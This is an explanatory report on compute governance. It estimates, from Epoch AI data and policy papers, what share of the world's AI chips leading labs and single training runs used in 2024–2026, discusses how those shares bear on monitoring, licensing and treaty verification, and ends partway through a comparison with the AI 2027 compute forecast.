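# How the Share of the World's AI Chips Used by One Lab or Training Run Affects Oversight

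## What a share of the world's AI chips means

AI chips are processors that data centers use to train and run AI systems. They do far more simple multiplications and additions at once than an ordinary computer's main processor can, and this arithmetic is most of the work in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. "Compute" is the usual word for both the chips and the computing power they supply. A few technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, and a few developers, usually called labs, use a growing share of them to build the most advanced models. Policy researchers follow these shares because outsiders can see and count chips more easily than anything else that goes into AI.

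### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it examples such as passages of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The whole process is called a training run. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, and chips similar to those used for training do the arithmetic for each one.

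Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, on numbers with a decimal point. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and at about twice that in the less precise 8-bit format.

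Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, calculate the size of a run by multiplying four quantities:

run size = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × duration in seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent in language model training, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months.

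Meta's Llama 3.1 405B language model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A single H100 chip running at 40 percent utilization would take about 3,000 years to do that much computation. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take about 67 days at the same utilization.

The figure for Llama comes from a different method, which uses the size of the model and its training data instead of the hardware. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the run size is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama that implies between 15 and 16 trillion tokens. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. The European Commission (2025) lets companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act use either method, and accepts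 an error of 30 percent either way. Any error in the run size carries over to a share computed from it.

By the same formula, half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of FLOP if utilization stays the same. The size of a run therefore does not determine how many of the world's chips it uses on a given day.

### Run share, lab share and owner share

Calculating a share of the world's AI chips requires a common unit for chips of different makes. Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles most of the public estimates in this field, uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

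The world stock is the total of all such chips. It can include every chip sold or only those already running in data centers, which usually happens weeks or months after sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows that assuming a lag of one quarter removes about a fifth of the chips from the count for the end of 2025, and assuming two quarters removes about two fifths. Counting fewer chips makes the same lab's share look noticeably larger.

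An invented example shows what people may mean by a company's or a training run's "share". Suppose the world has 10 million H100e in operation. A cloud company, Northgrid, owns 3 million of them. A lab, Alder, owns none but rents 1 million from Northgrid and 500,000 from other owners. Alder trains a new model on 200,000 of its rented chips for three months, while using the rest to run experiments and answer users' requests.

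| Quantity | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Northgrid's owner share | 3 million of 10 million chips | 30% |
| Alder's lab share | 1.5 million of 10 million chips | 15% |
| Chips the run occupies while it lasts | 200,000 of 10 million chips | 2% |
| Run share over a year | 2% of the chips for a quarter of the year | 0.5% |

Owner share is the part of the world's AI chips that a company owns, including chips it rents to others. Lab share is the part that a developer uses for research, training and serving users, whoever owns the chips. The million chips that Alder rents from Northgrid count toward Northgrid's owner share and Alder's lab share, so adding owner shares to lab shares would count them twice. Run share is the part of the computing output of the world's AI chips that one training run uses over a stated period.

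The 2 percent and the 0.5 percent in the table describe the same run. The first is the share of the world's chips that the run uses on a given day, which is useful to an inspector, and the second is its share of a year's computing, which is useful to an economist. The gap between them widens as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025. If the stock in the example also tripled over the year, from 10 to 30 million, it would average about 18 million, and a run in the first quarter would account for a little under 0.3 percent of the year's output. A cluster that stayed at 200,000 chips would fall from 2 percent of the stock in January to 0.7 percent in December.

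Published run shares must also treat utilization the same way to be comparable. The table divides the run's chip-time by the world's chip-time. Dividing the FLOP the run actually performed, at 40 percent utilization, by the world's peak output would give 0.2 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

Run share is much smaller than lab share mainly because a lab uses its chips for much more than training the model it releases. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, the lab runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The lab also uses some of its chips for inference.

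Real companies are harder to sort than Northgrid and Alder. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Google rents out some of its chips and divides the rest between its own lab, Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising, so Google's owner share is a poor guide to DeepMind's lab share. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting the chips used for this as the lab's changes the estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

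### Why compute might be governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for overseeing AI through chips. First, compute matters because models have become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers have used more compute to train them. Second, compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it has four properties that they mostly lack.

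Training an advanced model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. An owner could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

Computing power is excludable. Only one user can use a given piece of it at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut others off, if necessary by unplugging it. Once an algorithm or dataset is published, people can copy it and nobody can take it back.

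An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and connections. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the same bottlenecks and adds that just three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-center chip design above 90 percent, but Epoch AI now thinks that Amazon's Trainium chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's computing fleet in late 2025.

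Three of these four properties do not depend on how large a share any lab uses. A cluster is detectable because of its absolute size, and chips could be counted just as easily if a thousand labs shared them equally. Concentration in the supply chain mainly means concentration among chipmakers. It involves the owners' shares only at the last stage, where a few cloud companies hold most of the data centers. Epoch AI puts the share of the five largest owners at 71 percent at the end of 2025. So even if Sastry and colleagues' argument is right, it does not establish that overseers gain when one lab's share rises.

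The argument also has limits that its proponents concede. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung and some of their coauthors summarize the full paper, notes that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Some specialized models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used less than 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what large language models like OpenAI's GPT-4 used. The summary also warns that central control over compute invites abuse by governments and companies, and acknowledges that several of the full paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

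### Monitoring, licensing and verification

An overseer can do three different things with information about chips, and each calls for different facts.

Monitoring means collecting information about where large clusters are, who owns them, who uses them and for what, and roughly how much compute each user consumes. Renting helps because it creates a record outside the lab. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies already hold enough billing and technical data to tell training from inference and to add up a customer's compute use without reading the customer's code. In the example, Northgrid's records would show a customer keeping many chips busy for three months on what looks like training. No outside firm holds such records when a lab runs on its parent company's chips, so Heim, Fist and colleagues want reporting duties to cover internal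 use as well.

Under licensing, a developer must get permission before it acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes licenses to deploy a model widely from licenses to develop one, and recommends considering the development license because thieves can steal a model before its release. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a version in which a regulator approves the developer's safety and security plan before training begins. A licensing authority therefore needs to know how large a run will be before it starts, which the developer can estimate from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The authority also needs some way to stop an applicant it turns down, and this is where excludability, the ability to keep a developer from getting chips, matters most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments let companies amass very large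 amounts of compute only if they comply.

Verification means checking that what a party has declared is true and complete. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must confirm that declared uses of chips match what the party said, and that no large undeclared uses exist in either known or hidden data centers. The second task requires a nearly full inventory of the world's chips. Monitoring Alder requires knowledge of its 1.5 million chips, but ruling out a secret run of the same size requires some assurance about all 10 million.

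How detailed the inventory must be depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verifiers could leave out data centers whose chips are too few or too weak for a large run, but cautions that developers may learn to spread one run across many small clusters.

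### Concentration and racing

If a handful of labs use most of the world's AI chips, monitors have fewer firms to watch and a licensing authority has fewer applicants. The benefit to verification is less clear, because a verifier worries about the chips nobody has accounted for. When a single training run needs only a percent or two of the world's chips, even a small unaccounted share may be enough for one. The owners and labs that are convenient to watch also have the most influence over the overseer. Whether concentration helps oversight on balance depends on how large the shares actually are and how reliably anyone can trace the remaining chips.

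In an AI race, each developer or state takes less care than it would like because it expects rivals to gain from any delay. Baker and colleagues give this as the reason states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check on one another. A limited supply of chips could weaken the pressure to race, since a rival that cannot get more chips cannot suddenly pull ahead. Scarcity could also strengthen that pressure. Any chip one lab rents is unavailable to its competitors, so each lab has a reason to buy early and buy more than it needs. A country cut off from foreign chips also has a reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can monitor.

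## Measured shares of labs, owners and single runs

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI chips, and the five labs with the most compute were using about 6 million. Labs rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates both numbers from chipmakers' accounts, companies' statements about electricity, press reports of cloud bills and estimates for individual data centers. The world total is fairly reliable, the figure for OpenAI is somewhat less so, and the figures for the labs inside Google and Meta are partly guesses.

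### Counting the world stock

Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* starts its count from chipmakers' revenue. It splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each type's revenue by its price. For the third quarter of 2024, nearly $20 billion in sales of H100-generation chips at around $25,000 each gives about 790,000 chips. For Google's chips, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, Google's partner in making them. Amazon and Huawei disclose less, so for their chips it relies on company statements and outside analysts.

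Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023, 6.9 million by the end of 2024, 16.5 million by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. For a single chip type in a single quarter, the high estimate is usually about twice the low one. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments of its recent generations, and least confident in its Amazon figures. It does not subtract retired chips or count those sold before 2022, but sales have grown so fast that neither omission changes the totals much.

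Some of the 20 million H100e were still in transit or awaiting installation. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install them, and later that year said it had cut this to weeks. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 servers reportedly waited months longer in early 2025 because the racks overheated. About 16 million H100e would have been operating at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. Epoch AI has little direct evidence on the length of the delay.

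### What five labs used

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (the division that builds Meta's most advanced models) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, acquired by SpaceX). For each lab, Epoch AI ran a model many times with different values for several uncertain inputs, and it reports the median result and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. The table gives these figures in millions of H100e, along with each lab's share of the 16 million H100e that were operating if installation took one quarter.

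| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of operating chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 38% |

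A longer installation delay shrinks the five labs' total as well as the world total, because the Google and Meta estimates start from the chips those companies bought and subtract the ones not yet installed. Keeping the labs' total at 6.13 million would therefore exaggerate their share, at 51 percent of 12 million. At the long-delay end of the researchers' ranges, the labs' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. The five labs therefore probably used between 38 and 47 percent of the world's operating chips. The chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise this share by up to about 3 percentage points.

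More than half of the world's AI computing power was used outside the labs covered by the estimates. Epoch AI says the likely users include smaller language-model companies, people running models that anyone can download, and systems for images, biology and recommendations. The remainder also includes some serious competitors, because the estimates leave out the internal labs of Amazon and Microsoft and every Chinese lab.

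### Turning power and cloud bills into chips

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company published the electrical capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100, with its share of the server and networking equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e. The 1.9 gigawatts could therefore power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation.

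The main uncertainty is what the gigawatts measure. They probably cover only the computing equipment, but the researchers allow a 10 percent chance that they also include cooling and other building loads. In that case, OpenAI had little more than 1 million H100e.

A lab's computing capacity can also be estimated from its cloud spending. Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity for 2024, but it reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute that year and $6.8 billion in 2025. A smooth curve through those totals suggests that it was spending about $3.6 billion a year around the start of 2025. At $1.95 an hour, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year, so $3.6 billion pays for about 210,000 of them. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the spending rate at one moment in a period of fast growth and on the average price a large customer pays.

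The researchers' estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The figure comes from a rival and fits poorly with press reports. It implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Possible explanations are that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and that the Amazon and Google chips it uses are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Independent estimates of Amazon's data centers make it plausible that Anthropic had more than 1 million H100e in total. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably also used most of a 200,000 H100e site in Mississippi.

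SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has said specifically how many chips each holds. The launch article for the estimates gives a total of 615,000 H100e and the documentation gives 635,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The Google and Meta figures are the weakest because the researchers have to guess how many of each company's chips go to its lab, although the chip purchases are fairly well documented. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were operating. Its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. The researchers assume that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57 percent of the other half. Together, these make up 46 percent of the operating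 chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The researchers say the allocation "involves significant guesswork" and anything from a third to two thirds is plausible.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of its own in operation. In mid-2025, some analysts guessed that the large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips. The researchers assign about half of the operating chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs and add about 90,000 H100e of rented compute. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that spending includes things other than AI, so the statement does not establish how Meta divided its chips.

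Neither DeepMind nor Meta Superintelligence Labs rents much from outside, so there is no cloud bill against which to check these two estimates.

### Whether the labs' share is rising

At the end of 2024 about 5 million H100e were operating, again assuming a one-quarter delay. The five labs used about 29 percent of them, compared with 38 percent a year later. This rise is uncertain. Both estimation methods are available for OpenAI, and they disagree about whether its share grew. Based on power figures, its share rose from 7.8 percent to 10.9 percent during 2025. Epoch AI's estimates from cloud bills are higher for the end of 2024 (506,000 H100e instead of 384,000) and slightly lower for the end of 2025 (1.64 million), which puts OpenAI's share at about 10 percent on both dates.

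The researchers prefer the power figures because turning a year's bill into a chip count for one date takes more assumptions. But the ranges from the two methods overlap, so the evidence that OpenAI's share grew in 2025 is fairly weak. The evidence that Anthropic's share grew is stronger, because its estimated computing power rose almost sixfold that year while the world stock roughly tripled.

Most of the evidence for 2026 covers spending and individual sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. It estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chips also become cheaper per unit of computing power each year, so both labs' shares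 probably rose in 2026, with Anthropic's rising more. However, converting these bills to H100e has become less reliable, because Anthropic has been buying in a hurry and may be paying a large premium, including for a rival's data center.

By the middle of 2026, SpaceX's Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after rentals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier.

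### Ownership is more concentrated than use

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, own far more chips than the leading labs use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The comparison with the five largest labs' 38 percent is rough, because the owners' figure is a share of chips sold and the labs' figure is a share of chips operating, but the gap is clearly large.

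Chip owners and labs only partly overlap. Google owns about a quarter of the world stock, while DeepMind uses about a tenth of the operating chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips and together use about 18 percent. SpaceXAI was the only independent lab that owned most of its chips. Of the 14 million H100e that the five companies own, Google and Meta hold a little over 7 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent to most of the outside labs, hold the other 7 million or so.

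An overseer could reach 71 percent of the chips by dealing with five owners, or about 40 percent by dealing with the five labs. Owner shares do not show exactly who controls the chips, because Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, Meta has begun to rent from Google and CoreWeave, and outside investors own part of some data centers.

The remaining 29 percent is harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns it to Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies, xAI and a large group of other buyers without a detailed breakdown. Its estimate for Chinese companies leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export controls, which would be the hardest to find in any inventory. Customs records suggest that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China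 makes itself.

Governments and universities once owned a much larger share of AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems and finds that companies' share of their total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but gaps in coverage would not easily explain such a large change.

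### How much of a lab's compute goes to final runs

A lab can use a tenth of the world's chips without using nearly that many for any one training run. The best evidence on how labs divide their compute is their spending. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, its 2024 compute costs were $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, plus a research cost that it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes that the research cost was about $2 billion for 2024, which brings the total for research and development, including training, to $5 billion. It estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025 cost about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of that total.

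Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared that spending with the cost of training the models the labs had released. It calculated the cost by dividing each model's training FLOP by the speed the chips achieve in practice, to get the chip time, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

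| Lab | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain, between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that figure is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models.

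With three labs and wide ranges, the figures show only that final runs took a small part of R&D spending at companies of very different sizes. They don't show whether labs behind the leaders spend a larger part of their budgets on final runs, as they might because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Labs keep their chips busier during final runs than during experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If chips reached 40 percent of peak speed in final runs and 20 percent in other R&D, final runs that took 10 percent of the spending would perform about 18 percent of the FLOP.

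Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, and R&D used about half of the company's total compute in 2025. A rule that covers only final runs would therefore leave out about 95 percent of such a lab's compute, including the experiments that make the final run succeed.

### The share of a single run

One way to estimate the share of the world's computing that a single run uses is to start with OpenAI's share and take the part that goes to final training runs. OpenAI used 10.9 percent of the operating chips, about half of its compute went to R&D, and 9.6 percent of its R&D spending went to final runs. Multiplying these gives about 0.52 percent. Because spending buys chip time, this is a share of the world's chip time, not of its FLOP.

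The calculation assumes that a one-quarter delay is right and that OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was typical of the year. It also combines data from different years. The lab share and the R&D fraction are for 2025, while the final-run fraction is for 2024. Using only 2024 data barely changes the answer. OpenAI's share at the end of 2024 was 7.8 percent by the power method, and 74 percent of its compute spending went to R&D. With the same final-run fraction, this gives 0.55 percent. Both results cover all the models OpenAI released in the period, although GPT-4.5, by far its largest run, accounts for most of the cost.

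A single run's share can also be calculated from its size. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than any other run whose size outsiders have been able to estimate. Assuming a one-quarter delay before chips start operating, the world's operating stock grew from about 5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2025 to 16.5 million at the end, and averaged about 10 million. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that average stock could have performed at most about 3.15 × 10^29 FLOP in the year. If the chips achieved a third of that, they performed about 10^29 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used 0.48 percent of it.

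Utilization is the weakest assumption in the Grok 4 calculation. At 20 percent utilization the share would be 0.8 percent, and at 60 percent it would be a little under 0.3 percent. The size of the run is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated it largely from xAI's often vague public statements. The calculation assumes the whole run took place in 2025. Any part that xAI did in late 2024 would count as a larger share, because the world's stock of chips was smaller then.

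Estimating chip time from the cost of a training run avoids the assumption about utilization. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 250 million hours on an H100, or 0.29 percent of the 88 billion H100e-hours available in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. The middle of those ranges is about 185 million H100-hours, or 0.8 percent of that year's total. That share is higher than the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, mainly because the GPT-4.5 estimate implies a larger OpenAI fleet than the company's power figures do.

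| Calculation | Working | Run share over a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final runs, 2025 and 2024 data | 10.9% × 50% × 9.6% | 0.52% |
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 data only | 7.8% × 74% × 9.6% | 0.55% |
| Grok 4, from its FLOP | 5 × 10^26 ÷ 1.05 × 10^29 | 0.48% |
| Grok 4, from its cost | 250 million ÷ 88 billion H100e-hours | 0.29% |
| GPT-4.5, from its cluster | 185 million ÷ 23.5 billion H100e-hours | 0.8% |

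The largest training runs of 2024 and 2025 each used roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing for a year. The true share could be half or double that, but it is very unlikely to have reached several percent.

A run's share was larger on a given day. If GPT-4.5 ran on about 63,000 H100s in mid-2024, when about 3 million H100e were operating, it used about 2 percent of the world's chips. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, so even if xAI had used all of them for Grok 4, the run would have used no more than 3 percent.

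The biggest data centers have stayed close to that level. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Those were about 2.5 percent and 3 percent of the operating stock at the time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At that rate it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about a month.

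### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice that in 2024. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 came five months later. The largest training run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little more than fourfold a year.

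Training GPT-4 may have used a larger share of the world's AI chips than training any of its successors. OpenAI trained it in 2022 on roughly 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that counts as about a third of an H100, so the run used about 8,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At the time, Nvidia had sold about 120,000 H100e since February of that year. The run therefore used at most 7 percent of the world's stock, and probably much less, because the stock also included chips sold earlier.

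Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6). World computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1). If both trends had continued, the largest run's share of the world's computing would have grown about 1.5-fold a year.

Compute per training run grew faster than supercomputer performance because runs also became longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, or 2.7-fold among those that companies own. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times, which amounts to about 1.7-fold a year when compute grows fivefold a year. Combined with the 2.7-fold growth in company-owned supercomputers, this gives about 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed growth. A count of the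 chips in use on a given day would not reflect the growth that comes from longer runs.

The trend toward larger training runs weakened in 2025. OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT model with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

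The reason is how labs divide a run's compute between two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in post-training, the developer refines its behavior and teaches it particular skills. Labs once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems at length, and these methods made extra post-training very productive.

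With the new methods, a lab could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competition with Anthropic and others allowed.

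OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run took less. The size of a run also became a poorer guide to the quality of the model. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and Meta's larger Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its competitors.

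In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 2.6-fold in a year, a run of that size would now use about 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing for a year. Labs may well have done larger runs since, perhaps for GPT-6, which Epoch AI expected to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But outsiders might not know, because they have had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

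It is also becoming harder to say where a run begins and ends. A lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the computing that went into the large model should count toward the smaller one's total.

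## Forecasts of how the shares will change

Forecasters who have published numbers expect the leading labs to use a growing share of the world's AI chips until at least the end of 2027. They disagree about how fast the share will rise and what will stop it. Single training runs need separate forecasts, because the size of a run depends on both how many chips a lab has and how it divides them.

### The arithmetic of a rising share

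A lab's compute equals the world stock multiplied by the lab's share of it, so over any period:

growth of the lab's compute = growth of the world stock × growth of the lab's share

In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold while the world's operating stock of AI chips grew 3.2-fold, so OpenAI's share rose from 7.8 to 10.9 percent.

A lab whose chip count grows faster than the world stock holds a rising share of that stock, and the share cannot pass 100 percent. If a lab starts with 10 percent of the chips and its annual growth factor is 1.5 times the stock's, its share is 15 percent after one year, 34 percent after three and 76 percent after five. Before the end of the sixth year, it would need more chips than exist. The number of years until the share reaches 100 percent is the logarithm of (1 ÷ starting share) divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two growth factors.

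Some forecasters estimate the labs' share of new chips instead. Suppose labs hold 18 percent of the stock and take a third of the chips added in a year when the stock grows 2.6-fold. Of every 2.6 chips at the end of the year, 1.6 are new, so the labs' share rises to about 27 percent. If they kept taking a third of new chips every year, their share would approach a third but never exceed it.

All these calculations depend on the growth rate of the world stock, which has fallen below its average since 2022 of 3.3-fold a year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Because the stock is the sum of past sales, its growth will also settle near 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at that pace. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in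 one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. So a lab with mostly recent chips can probably run a larger share of the world's agents than its share of H100e suggests.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. A supplement to it, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many chips the companies in the scenario would have. It projects that the world stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's stock would grow 3.4-fold a year. It also projects that each of the top two or three developers will use 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027.

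Dean got the 2.25 by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon area, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Silicon was plentiful, since AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean thought the bottlenecks would be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected them to double output instead, but lowered that estimate because each new generation is harder to make.

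The forecast for shares involves more guesswork. Dean expected AI developers to earn tens of billions of dollars a year and use the money to crowd out smaller customers. Google and Meta would move 80 to 90 percent of their chips to their most advanced AI work, up from about 30 percent. The share of the world's AI compute used by everyone outside the leading companies and China would fall from 41 percent to 22 percent. Dean put OpenAI in the lead with 20 percent, but only as an illustration.

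Epoch AI's later estimates allow a check on the first year.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million sold |
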